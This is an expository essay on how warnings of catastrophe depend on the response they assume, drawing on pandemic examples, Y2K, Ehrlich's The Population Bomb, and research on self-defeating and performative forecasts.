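# Conditional forecasts of catastrophe and the response they assume

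## What a warning of catastrophe can mean

A warning of catastrophe usually combines a forecast with a condition, as in "Without mitigation, this virus will cause a catastrophe." Epidemiologists and climate scientists have issued warnings like this for decades, and AI researchers now issue them about their own field. Many of these warnings include a probability. Its meaning depends on the assumed response, which is the preventive or adaptive action, if any, that the forecaster takes to be in place. People can read "without mitigation" in at least three ways.

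Taken strictly, a warning that a pandemic will be catastrophic "if nothing is done" assumes that nobody responds. There is no quarantine or vaccine, and people with a cough go to work. This is a no-action baseline, a baseline being the course of events against which people measure a warning or a policy. A health minister is more likely to assume a current-policy baseline, in which existing laboratories go on testing, hospitals follow the rules they already have, and parliament adds nothing. A journalist who asks "So will there be a catastrophe?" is using an expected-response baseline, and wants to know what the speaker would bet on after allowing for everything that governments and frightened citizens will probably do.

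### Forecast, projection, scenario, warning

A forecast, or prediction, states what the speaker thinks will happen or how probable it is. A projection describes what would follow from a set of assumptions. For example, if each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. That calculation is correct even if everyone stays indoors and the tenth round never happens. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, makes this distinction in the glossary to its 2022 report on mitigation, where it notes that projections, unlike predictions, depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". A scenario is a plausible and internally consistent description of how the future may develop, such as one in which the virus arrives in winter, the vaccine comes a year late and borders stay open. It need not have a probability,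 and the IPCC counts scenarios as neither predictions nor forecasts.

A projection can easily turn into a forecast. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary for users of its climate data, defines a forecast as a projection that someone has labelled "most likely". Some specialists also confuse projections with predictions. Official guidelines for climate scientists use "prediction" for probable developments and "projection" for possible ones. When Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch surveyed climate scientists, however, about 29% associated probable developments with projections, and about 20% associated possible developments with predictions. Bray (2013) recalled these figures in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, when the two repeated the questions. Newspaper readers can hardly be expected to use the words more carefully than the scientists who produce the numbers,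 a sizeable minority of whom use them loosely.

The looseness also helps whoever publishes the number. The demographer Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, observed that a population projection encourages readers to take its middle figure as what will happen, while its form lets the author disown that reading later. The statistical agency is responsible only for calculating what follows from its assumptions, and anyone who uses the result as a forecast does so at their own risk. Keyfitz did not treat this as simple bad faith. No agency can take responsibility for describing the future in advance, and institutions have to protect themselves while supplying something people need. Still, the arrangement leaves nobody responsible for the forecast that readers take from the projection.

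A warning tells people of a danger so that they can do something about it. Weather services have made the term quite exact. The National Weather Service's *Watch, Warning, and Advisory Definitions* provide for a "watch" when the risk of a hazard has risen significantly but its occurrence, place or timing is still uncertain, and for a "warning" when the hazard is occurring or very probably will. NOAA's *Warn-on-Forecast*, from the service's parent agency, adds the practical side: a warning is an urgent call for the public to take action. With a tornado these two halves never interfere with each other. People who go down to the cellar change the number of deaths and leave the tornado as it was, so its probability is the same whether they listen or not. With a virus, the action that the warning calls for changes the probability of the very event in the warning. (So it does with most of the dangers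 that people call catastrophic risks.)

Ordinary warnings are often conditional too. Ayodele (2017), in *The Felicity and Discursive Structure of Warnings on Tobacco Advertisement in Nigeria*, adopts the philosopher John Searle's view that most warnings have the underlying form "If you do not do X, then Y will happen." Speakers often leave out the first half. One notice that Ayodele examines says that smokers "are liable to die young", and the reader has to supply "unless you stop". That is easy with cigarettes, where there is one obvious thing to do and one person to do it, but much harder with a virus or a new technology, where the missing clause might cover anything from a hygiene campaign to a worldwide ban.

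The condition also changes what kind of statement the warning is. According to the article *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions*, an unconditional warning generally works as an assertion, a claim that something is so, whereas a conditional one is best explained as several speech acts at once (things a person does by saying something, such as promising or advising). Townspeople can tell by morning whether "The dike will break tonight" was true. "Reinforce the dike or it will break" is partly advice, and if they take it, they can't tell by morning whether the dike would have broken without the work.

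### One danger, three figures

A person who gives an event a probability of 25% considers it as likely as drawing a marked ball from a bag in which one ball in four is marked. A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome among only the cases in which some condition holds, while an unconditional probability covers all cases.

Now suppose that a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe from the virus at 60% if governments do not respond and at 10% if they do, and thinks a response 70% likely. Picture a hundred such viruses. Governments respond to 70 of them, and a tenth of those, 7, end in catastrophe anyway. They do not respond to the remaining 30, of which 60%, or 18, end in catastrophe. Altogether 25 of the hundred go badly. The same sum in percentages weights each conditional risk by how likely its condition is:

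0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%

So this forecaster can truthfully say that the risk is 60%, 25%, or 10%. The 60% and 10% figures are conditional forecasts that assume different responses. The 25% figure is an unconditional forecast, which weights the risk under each of the two possible responses by how likely that response is. None of the three is more cautious or more alarmist than the others, but a headline writer who leaves out the conditions can make the same forecaster sound frantic one day and relaxed the next.

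The example has no separate figure for present policy because it covers only two cases, one with the response and one without. The current-policy figure is 10% if the law already provides for the response and the authorities will carry it out, and 60% if the law makes no such provision. Most real policies fall in between, which is one reason "if things go on as they are" needs to be spelled out.

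Once governments have decided whether to respond, the risk is 10% or 60%. The 25% is the forecaster's estimate before anyone knows what they will decide. It is the right number for someone who must plan now and cannot influence the decision, such as an insurer. It is close to useless for a government deciding whether to respond, because it averages the risks of the two options the government is choosing between.

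Because the unconditional figure combines a judgement about the virus with a judgement about politics, it can hide both agreement and disagreement about the virus. Two people might both accept the 60% risk without a response and the 10% risk with one. If one thinks a response is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely, they arrive at 15% and 50%. They appear to disagree about the virus, but they disagree only about what governments will do. A third person might put the risk at 30% without a response and 5% with one, and think a response is 20% likely. This person arrives at the original forecaster's 25% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%), despite thinking the unopposed virus is half as dangerous.

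Unfolding Atlas' essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that estimates of AI risk vary so widely partly because some people silently assume heavy investment in safety or strict regulation, and others do not. A reader replied that many predictions that seem unconditional are really about a "default trajectory", the path things are on now. If that is right, even a forecaster who gives a single number without any "if" may be assuming a condition. Such unstated assumptions could plausibly explain some of the disagreement, but neither the essay nor the reply estimates how much.

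### When nothing happens

If governments do respond and the virus fades, many people will think the warning was foolish. This is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the danger seem to have been small. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), puts it more sharply: the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. Everyone blames the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but Tabarrok asks how much credit he would have got for missing it. One critic of Tabarrok's own work cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated predictions of a disaster that never came. Tabarrok replies that one reason it never came was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries cut the substances that destroy ozone. He thinks the paradox also affects planning,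 because politicians are rewarded for dealing with emergencies and gain little by avoiding them. The British inquiry into COVID-19 found that the country's planners had concentrated on coping with the impact of a disease rather than on stopping its spread.

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the warning may have been accurate or mistaken. Suppose two people each warn of a 60% risk if governments don't respond. The first is correct, and a response lowers the risk to 10%, while the second is mistaken because the risk is 10% with or without a response. If governments believe and respond to both, the chance that nothing happens is 90% in each case, so an observer who sees no catastrophe learns nothing about which warning was accurate. If the mistaken warner's danger had been wholly imaginary, the chances would be 100% for that warner and 90% for the accurate one, and the absence of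 a catastrophe would be weak evidence for the sceptics. The outcomes would have distinguished the two warnings at all well only if governments had done nothing, since the chance of no catastrophe would then have been 40% for the accurate warner and 90% for the mistaken one.

The millennium bug is a real example. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and could not tell 2000 from 1900, and engineers warned of widespread failures at the turn of the century. An article in The Conversation puts the worldwide cost of preparation at around US$300 billion. The date passed with little more than minor problems, and many people came to believe that the danger had been exaggerated, perhaps to enrich programmers. In *The Y2K Scare*, the economist Quiggin judges most of the spending unproductive or at least misdirected. Making the argument more fully, Quiggin (2005) accepts that the work prevented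 some relatively minor problems, but holds that a cheaper policy of "fix on failure", repairing things when they broke, would have been enough.

The quiet New Year does not favour either side, because both expected one after so much work. Quiggin points to evidence that was available early in 1999. Sceptics also cited South Korea and Russia as countries that had done little without serious consequences. That is better evidence than the calm in countries that spent heavily, because the condition "without a response" more or less held there. How much better depends on whether South Korea and Russia relied as heavily on vulnerable software, and on how far repairs made elsewhere protected them.

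Vague warnings are even harder to sort. Someone who said only "there will be a catastrophe" can say afterwards that they meant "without mitigation", and no one can check. An opponent can just as easily insist that it was an unconditional prediction and that it was wrong. Keyfitz's disowned projection raises the same problem, with lower stakes.

A warning should therefore state the response it assumes. Unfolding Atlas recommends giving more than one conditional forecast, so that the same person can warn that the world is on course for disaster if nobody responds and also give an accurate prediction that allows for countermeasures. The essay's main reason is that some forecasts are self-defeating, because people's reactions to them make them wrong. But stating the assumed response matters even when nobody reacts, because the 60%, the 25% and the 10% differ before anyone hears the forecast.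 The forecaster in the example could say, "I put the risk at 60% if governments do not respond and at 10% if they do, and I think a response 70% likely, which makes 25% overall." A listener who disagrees could then say which number they think is wrong.

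## What a warning must say about the response it assumes

Giving listeners the 60%, the 10% and the 25% together, each with its condition, is helpful. There is also an argument that anyone who issues a warning owes people the conditions:

1. A warning should be able to turn out wrong.
2. When people respond and nothing happens, that barely tests a claim about what would have happened if nobody had responded.
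3. A warner who leaves the response unstated can choose afterwards which claim the warning made.
4. So the warner should state the assumed response beforehand.

The conclusion seems right, but most of the steps need some repair.

### Whether a warning has to be able to be wrong

If no outcome can count against a warning, a person risks nothing by issuing it. Someone could warn of ten disasters a year and claim credit for any that occurred, without being faulted for the rest. Listeners could not tell this person from a warner who knew something.

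One quiet year doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, because a catastrophe forecast at 60% should fail to occur four times in ten. It is still reasonable to require that some possible outcomes should lower a listener's confidence in the forecaster and others should raise it.

People sometimes defend warnings as a kind of insurance. A householder with a fire policy doesn't feel cheated if the house never burns down, and a 5% risk of catastrophe may be well worth acting on even though nothing will come of it nineteen times in twenty. That is a good reason to act on small probabilities, but the 5% estimate can still be far too high. A householder whose real risk is one in a million overpays for a policy priced for a 5% risk.

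Researchers can also test a warning with evidence other than the outcome. Epidemiologists can study how fast a virus spreads, or find a town that did nothing, much as sceptics about the millennium bug pointed to countries that had made few preparations. But to identify such a town, they need to know what the forecaster counted as doing nothing.

### What a quiet outcome shows

The forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe from the virus at 60% without a response and 10% with one. A sceptic puts it at 1% either way. Governments respond, and no catastrophe follows. The sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the forecaster gave it 90%. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the outcome favours the sceptic. Here it is 0.99/0.90, or about 1.1 to 1. If governments had not responded and there had still been no catastrophe, it would have been 0.99/0.40,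 or about 2.5 to 1.

A listener who began with even odds between the two would end up 52% confident in the sceptic after a response, and 71% confident without one. The same division works for the cases in which the catastrophe comes:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Governments respond | 1.1 to 1 for the sceptic | 10 to 1 for the warner |
| Governments do not respond | 2.5 to 1 for the sceptic | 60 to 1 for the warner |

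So the weakness is confined to quiet outcomes. A catastrophe in spite of a response would be strong evidence for the warner.

The 1.1 is calculated using the 10%, not the 60%, so the outcome directly tests only what the warner said about a world that responds. To say it "barely tests" the 60% is therefore an overstatement. The outcome is only indirect evidence about that figure, since someone who was wrong about one figure may be wrong about the other.

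The more a warner expects a response to reduce the risk, the less a quiet outcome after that response counts against the warning. The sceptic put the risk at 1%. If the warner put it at 60% with or without a response, any quiet outcome would favour the sceptic by 2.5 to 1. If the warner put it at 60% without a response and 1% with one, a quiet outcome after a response would favour neither, because both had put the risk at 1% in that case.

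Weak evidence adds up if the cases are independent. Ten factors of 1.1 multiplied together make about 2.6, so ten quiet outcomes after ten responses count for about as much as one quiet outcome without a response. This helps somewhat in judging a person who issues a warning every flu season, but it helps very little with catastrophes that come once a century, if at all.

### Choosing the reading afterwards

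To use the table, a listener has to know which row applies. Suppose governments close the airports for two weeks and put up some posters, and the virus fades. The warner loses by 1.1 to 1 if those measures count as a response, and by 2.5 to 1 if they don't. A warner who never explained what would count as a response can choose the top row, which gives the smaller loss.

This need not be dishonest. People often haven't decided, even privately, whether they are giving the odds they would bet at or describing what will happen unless somebody acts. They may also have a motive for leaving the matter open. Unfolding Atlas suggests that climate scientists worry that allowing for countermeasures in a forecast will defuse the alarm that drives those countermeasures. The essay offers this as a reason they tend to sound more conservative in their papers than in the popular media.

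Dumas points out that many warnings depend heavily on context for their meaning. Context can settle how to read a warning, as it does for the notice about smokers dying young, but it seldom does for warnings about a pandemic.

The conclusion follows with those corrections, but it is narrower than it may look. If governments respond, the 60% forecast remains untested, however carefully the warner worded it. Stating the response beforehand only prevents the warner from choosing the row later.

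### What the statement has to fix

For the virus, a statement of the assumed response has to answer six questions.

- Who acts? It could be one national government, all of them, or firms and private citizens as well.
- Which measures do they take? "Mitigation" might mean a vaccine, closed schools or a leaflet about washing hands.
- How strong are the measures? A ban that the police enforce and a ban that everyone ignores can have the same wording.
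- By when? If cases double every week, a government that waits four weeks faces sixteen times as many.
- Do spontaneous changes in behaviour count? Frightened people stay at home without an order. If that is a response, a severe epidemic with no response may never occur, and the 60% will never face a test. If it isn't, the 60% must already allow for it.
- How will anyone tell whether the condition held? The statement should name a record, or a person who decides.

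The catastrophe needs similar treatment, with a size, a place and a date.

"Without mitigation, this virus will cause a catastrophe" answers none of these questions. A testable version might go as follows:

"A response means that the national government closes all schools and bans indoor gatherings of more than fifty people by 1 March, and keeps both orders in force for at least eight weeks, as recorded in the official gazette. Anything less counts as no response. I put the chance that the virus kills more than 100,000 people in this country by 31 December, as counted by the statistics office, at 60% without a response and 10% with one. Both figures allow for people who stay at home voluntarily."

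This still isn't perfect. The gazette lists orders and tells nobody whether people obeyed them, so a government that closes the schools only on paper has "responded". "Anything less" also puts a government that acted a week late together with one that did nothing, and the 60% is an average over both. A warner who thinks that difference matters can add a third figure. (Whether anybody would read to the end of such a warning is a separate problem.)

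### The Population Bomb

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968), one of the best-known failed warnings of the last century, did state the response it assumed. It forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, wrote the book with his wife Anne, whom the cover does not credit. It sold three million copies, according to Stanford Magazine's *biologist who warned about population growth*.

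The word "any" covers every actor, every measure and every strength of measure. If the famines failed to arrive, Ehrlich could not say that the warning had worked, because he had already said that no crash programme could prevent them. A forecast that holds under every response is the easiest kind to test, because the outcome counts for or against it whatever the world does in the meantime. Ehrlich gave no probability, but someone who writes like this can hardly mean less than 95%. If a sceptic put the chance of mass famine at 1%, its absence favours the sceptic by 0.99/0.05, or about 20 to 1.

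Ehrlich's forecast failed the test. There were famines in the 1970s, in Ethiopia and Bangladesh among other places, but none on the scale he predicted. He had also written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but the rate fell. A blog post from Cambridge University Press gives much of the credit to the green revolution, in which farmers adopted improved strains of key crops and food production kept up with demand. It adds that famine is now known to result mostly from civil war or government policy.

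A forecast of what will happen whatever people start doing now has to include what they are already doing. A defender of Ehrlich might object that the green revolution was already under way in 1968 and so was not a crash programme "embarked upon now", but that makes his forecast harder to defend. He knew about the new varieties of wheat and rice and called them a hopeful sign, but thought it too early to judge their potential.

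Ehrlich did qualify his forecast. In the same paragraph, he allowed that programmes to produce more food could save many lives, though without population control they would bring only "a stay of execution". Later he sketched three scenarios and told readers that they were "just possibilities, not predictions", although even the most optimistic has perhaps half a billion people starving. The appendix reprints letters from people who shared his concern but assumed other responses. One told a senator that the situation was almost certainly hopeless if the country did no more than it was already doing. Another told a Lutheran leader that some of the five hundred million people in danger might live if population control came within a few years. A determined reader could therefore find a milder warning in the book, but it became famous for the one on its opening page.

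In the revised edition, Ehrlich also extended the period of predicted starvation to "the 1970s and 1980s" and kept the words about crash programmes. The forecast failed in the added decade as well.

In a 2009 article, *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Paul and Anne Ehrlich conceded that the famines had been smaller than they expected, and named the green revolution as the main reason. So it was a little unfair of some critics to think, as Stanford Magazine reports they did, that Ehrlich never acknowledged that his predictions might have been wrong. The green revolution explains the mistake but doesn't excuse it, because Ehrlich had forecast the famines "in spite of any crash programs". The Ehrlichs also argued that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968, and that the book had if anything been too optimistic about the future. The 300 million is a terrible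 toll, but it covers four decades. Ehrlich's own minimum for deaths from starvation in 1968, before the famines he forecast, was three and a half million a year. At that rate, 140 million people would have starved in forty years with no worsening, and that leaves out most deaths from related diseases.

The claim about a stay of execution is harder to judge, because it has no date and its condition is unclear. Ehrlich defined population control as conscious regulation of numbers to suit society as a whole, and dismissed family planning, which leaves the number of children to the parents, as a failure. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world since 1968. Some of the fall came from government coercion and much of it from couples who wanted fewer children. A defender of the claim could therefore say either that the world adopted population control and so avoided the famines, or that it didn't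 and the famines are still coming.

Ehrlich offered one more defence in the last chapter of his 1968 book. It was a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a mistaken believer loses nothing. If the book was wrong, Ehrlich wrote, "people will still be better fed, better housed, and happier" because of the efforts it called for. This implies that it matters little whether a warning is wrong. But those efforts also did harm. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, thinks Ehrlich's heavy emphasis on population growth proved unwarranted and contributed to oppressive measures in several very large countries. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects to a scientific journal's tribute that called Ehrlich a visionary, and recalls that he envisaged American helicopters and surgical instruments for a campaign of coercive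 sterilisation in India. People subjected to such a response have a strong interest in whether the warning behind it can turn out wrong.

### Vague conditions and whole societies

A critic might say that requiring a warning to state the response it assumes achieves little, because a vague condition protects the warning from being proved wrong as well as no condition does. "Without adequate mitigation, this virus will cause a catastrophe" mentions a response but can't be proved wrong, because the mitigation can be called inadequate if the catastrophe comes and adequate if it doesn't. Ehrlich's call for "determined and successful efforts" at population control has a similar weakness, since people find out only later whether an effort was successful.

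The critic is right about such conditions. They may even be worse than silence, because a listener can mistake them for genuine ones. But that is a reason to keep asking for answers to the six questions. The answers are precise enough if two people who disagree about the virus would still agree on whether the condition held. They would judge from a full record of what governments and citizens did, without being told whether the catastrophe came.

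No forecaster can list everything that millions of people will do about a pandemic, which is the other complaint, but a condition only has to divide the possible responses into two or three groups. The forecast averages over the responses within each group, as the 60% above does with the late government and the idle one. Any forecaster who gives a figure for "no mitigation" has already averaged over some responses and is only being asked to say roughly which ones.

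A condition that lists measures is clumsier but more useful than one that names their effect, such as "if by April each infected person infects fewer than one other". The effect covers everything that anyone might do, including spontaneous caution, and epidemiologists can estimate it. But any epidemic that meets this condition must shrink, so readers learn little about the danger from the forecast, and a minister can't tell from it which measures would be enough.

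With a new technology, people may not yet know which measures would work. A forecaster can then define the condition by effort, such as a law in force by a certain date or a sum of money spent, and let the probability reflect the doubt about whether that effort would help. A forecaster who can't define the condition even that roughly can still give an unconditional forecast, which requires a definition of the catastrophe and a date but no description of the response.

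## Forecasts that change their own outcome

An unconditional forecast doesn't have to describe the response, but people may respond because of it. If a forecaster announces a 60% risk from the virus and every government acts on the news, the risk falls to 10%, so the forecast is self-defeating. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. When people hear that a bank is likely to fail, they take their money out, and the bank fails.

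The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority changes the economic activity it describes and so invalidates itself (summarised in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). He thought this problem affected predictions about society in general but not predictions about nature. A pandemic is partly social and partly natural, because the spread of a virus depends on how people respond to it.

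### The forecast that stays true

In 1954, a few years after the sociologist Robert Merton had revived the subject with an essay on self-fulfilling prophecies, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which can't influence events because forecasters keep them to themselves, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could influence events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Voters may flock to the side that a poll puts ahead, or rally to the one it puts behind. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on public prices in betting markets, notes that the trailing side can also benefit if the leading side's supporters think victory inevitable and don't bother to vote. Grunberg, Modigliani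 and Simon all concluded that a correct public prediction is possible, provided that people's reactions change continuously with the prediction.

The virus shows how this works. Until now the forecaster has thought a response 70% likely whatever anyone published. Suppose instead that governments take their cue from the forecast, and that the chance of a response equals the published figure, F. The risk is still 10% with a response and 60% without one, so the true risk after publication is

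F × 10% + (1 − F) × 60% = 0.6 − 0.5F

| Published forecast | True risk after publication |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55% |
| 25% | 47.5% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

The forecaster's old figure of 25% is now much too low because it reassures governments, and 60% is too high because it alarms them. Only 40% stays true once people have read it. It is the solution of F = 0.6 − 0.5F, called a fixed point because the reaction to a forecast of 40% results in a risk of 40%.

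At least one forecast must be correct after it is published if the true risk varies continuously with the forecast, meaning that it never jumps. If R(F) is the true risk after someone publishes F, the forecast is correct when the gap R(F) − F is zero. Because a risk can't be below 0% or above 100%, the gap is zero or positive when F is 0% and zero or negative when F is 100%. In the example it goes from 0.6 to −0.9. Since R is continuous, the gap has to be zero for some forecast from 0% to 100%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's argument with a pencil line that crosses a square from its left edge to its right without leaving the square. The line has to touch the square's rising diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper. A forecaster who predicts many quantities at once needs a more powerful result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also requires continuity.

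A reader of Unfolding Atlas' essay on self-defeating predictions used this argument to deny that they are paradoxical. For warnings, the result is slightly stronger than the theorem guarantees. If a higher forecast always brings more response and so less risk, R slopes downwards and can cross the rising diagonal only once, so there is never more than one correct forecast.

When a forecast affects its own outcome, several different answers may each come true if given. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 10% may come true by frightening them off, and an answer of 90% may come true by bringing in money, so whoever chooses between the two is deciding the company's future. Heitzig would have AI systems built only to answer questions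 report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that they have nothing to choose. Warnings of a food shortage might raise the same difficulty, since they can cause hoarding.

A forecaster could try to avoid these problems by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. Heitzig objects that this assumption is false as soon as somebody reads it, so the forecast describes the wrong world. The objection is fair if people will use the forecast as a prediction. It has less force against a warning, because the person giving a warning often describes an outcome in the hope that people will avoid it.

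A wrong forecast can also be more useful than the correct one. If a forecaster publishes 40%, the forecast is correct and the risk is 40%. If the forecaster publishes 100% instead, governments are certain to respond and the risk falls to 10%, which makes the forecast badly wrong. Climate scientists who fear that an accurate forecast would reduce public alarm face a milder version of this problem.

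### Knowing how people will react

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting society arise even when a prediction is kept private, and that publishing it adds little to them. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) argues that the 1954 papers showed only that a forecast could be accurate despite people's reactions to it.

The less optimistic view seems closer to the truth, because a fixed point may exist without anybody being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters would have to know R, including how far people will believe them. Suppose governments are more sceptical than the forecaster thinks, and the chance of a response is only half the published figure. The true risk is then 0.6 − 0.25F, and the correct forecast rises by eight points to 48%, even though the virus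 is the same.

Forecasters might learn by trial and error. If they first publish 25%, and then each time publish the risk that followed their previous forecast, their forecasts run 25%, 47.5%, 36.3%, 41.9%, 39.1% and so on, with the error halving each time. Palacio-Vera's own model also relies on repetition. In it, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and the results depend on how many of them are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a route they expect to be crowded. With enough hermits, society settles at a stable outcome, which forecasters can predict publicly without knowing how far people believe them.

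Traffic forecasters can correct their figures over repeated rounds, but forecasters of once-a-century catastrophes get no second round. They have to work out the reaction to their forecast beforehand, so someone forecasting a pandemic has to be an expert on governments as well as on viruses.

### Reactions that jump

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which no correct forecast exists. Policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases exceeds 50%. In this simplified world, distancing always works, and without it there are always many cases. A forecast of 50% or less therefore makes many cases certain, and a higher forecast makes them impossible, so every forecast is wrong.

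The same problem can arise with less extreme risks. Suppose governments respond to the virus in the running example only when the forecast exceeds 50%. The true risk is then 60% after a forecast of 50% or lower and 10% after a higher one, so no forecast is correct. This happens only when the threshold lies between the two risks, which is where a sensible government might well put it. If governments responded only to forecasts above 70%, a forecast of 60% would prompt no action and be correct. If they responded to anything above 5%, the correct forecast would be 10%.

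Sources disagree about how common such jumps are. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Henshel's 1995 objection that societies seldom react continuously, so the 1954 results rarely apply. The reader of Unfolding Atlas thinks the opposite, and compares the exceptions to a friend who deliberately tries to spoil your prediction of his half-marathon time. Real thresholds certainly exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed level. Thresholds are not the only obstacle. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

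For forecasts of a probability, though, jumps are less of a problem than Henshel's objection suggests, because forecasters rarely know exactly where the jump is. Suppose governments have a sharp threshold, and the forecaster thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between 30% and 50%. From the forecaster's point of view, the chance of a response then rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 30% to certainty at 50%. There is again a correct forecast, at just under 39%. But a forecaster who started at 40% and corrected the figure after each round would move away from it, publishing 35%, 47.5%, 16%, 60%, 10%, and then alternating between 60% and 10% indefinitely. And if the government has published its threshold as a rule, the forecaster knows where the jump is, so the chance of a response no longer rises gradually.

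Perdomo shows that forecasters can handle even a known jump in how the outcome responds to their forecasts if they choose those forecasts partly at random. In his example, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who chooses between 50% and slightly above 50% by coin toss is right on average. Checks that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically can't detect the one-point error in each forecast. Perdomo proves that, however people react, forecasters with enough repeated cases can always find random forecasts that pass a chosen set of such checks.

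He also shows that this may be worth little. The coin-tossing forecaster says about 50% every time, and the event happens about half the time. Someone who forecast 0% would make the true probability 1%, and someone who forecast 100% would make it 99%, so either would nearly always be right about what happened. The coin-tosser's forecasts are about the least informative available. In the virus example, with a threshold of 50%, a forecaster could publish 50% about four times in five and 51% otherwise. The forecasts and the risk would both average about 50%, but chance would determine whether governments responded to a pandemic.

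### One forecast for each response

Unfolding Atlas recommends conditional forecasts as the way out, and Boeken and colleagues work out when they succeed. In their example the forecaster can say that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers compare the two figures and impose distancing. Few cases follow, as the forecaster said they would after distancing, and the figure for no distancing is correct as well, though nobody will see it come true. (How to reward forecasters for accuracy about both figures is a harder problem, which the same paper takes up.)

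The general result needs some notation. Let Y be the outcome, A the response and F the published forecast. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the expression do(F) to mean that someone sets F to a particular value from outside. In a diagram whose arrows show what may influence what, this removes every arrow leading into F and leaves the others in place. A single forecast is correct if

F = P(Y | do(F)),

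that is, if it equals the probability of the outcome once someone has published it. A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each possible response a, and is correct if each of them equals P(Y | A = a, do(F)). There is no need to look for a fixed point if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

This equation means that, among cases with the same response, the risk does not depend on what the forecaster published. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance.

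Their Theorem 1 concerns a causal diagram, which shows the possible influences without their strengths. The theorem states that these conditions are equivalent:

- every model that fits the diagram has a correct conditional forecast;
- every model that fits the diagram is forecast-invariant;
- A separates F from Y in the diagram, in symbols Y ⊥ F | A.

If the forecast influences the response, the separation requires that all of the forecast's influence on the outcome pass through the response, and that the response and the outcome share no hidden cause. Together, these conditions guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists, however strong the influences are. If either fails, some models still have a correct conditional forecast, but others have none.

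A forecast can be impossible to get right if it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the response. Boeken and colleagues prove this by choosing the strengths of the effects so that at least one of the forecaster's probabilities is always wrong. In the virus example, the risk is 60% unless the forecaster has given 60% for some response, in which case the risk is 10%. Giving 60% for any response therefore makes the forecast for that response wrong. If the forecaster never gives 60%, the risk stays at 60% and the forecasts for all the responses are wrong.

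Nature is unlikely to behave this way, but forecasts often influence outcomes by another route. The sample warning about school closures, for instance, counted only government orders as a response, and its figures allowed for people who stay at home voluntarily. How many do so depends on how frightening the figures are. Suppose that the risk without government orders would be 60% if nobody had heard a forecast, and that voluntary caution lowers it by a fifth of whatever figure the forecaster publishes for that case. The correct figure then satisfies f = 0.6 − 0.2f, which gives 50%. To be right, the forecaster has to solve the kind of problem that the conditional forecast was meant to avoid. Alternatively, the forecaster can count voluntary caution as part of the response and give separate figures for a frightened public and a calm one.

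Boeken and colleagues admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention a study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland that avoided the problem by instead forecasting only a short way ahead, before unknown policy changes could have much effect. Short-term forecasts are useful to a hospital planning next week's beds, but they don't help someone who is warning of a catastrophe in order to change policy.

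### When the danger prompts the response

People respond more readily to a danger that looks serious, so the severity of the danger affects both whether they respond and whether a catastrophe follows. A hidden factor that affects both is called a confounder, and it can distort a conditional forecast.

Suppose that a danger is equally likely to be severe or mild. If it is severe, people respond 90% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 80% without a response and 30% with one. If it is mild, they respond 20% of the time, and the risks are 10% and 2%. Out of a thousand such dangers, one would expect the following:

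| | Severe | Mild | Catastrophes | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People respond | 450 | 100 | 135 + 2 = 137 | 25% |
| People do not respond | 50 | 400 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 18% |

Catastrophes are more common where people responded, even though responding lowers the risk from both kinds of danger. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because people respond more often to the more serious danger, just as intensive care has a high death rate because doctors send the sickest patients there.

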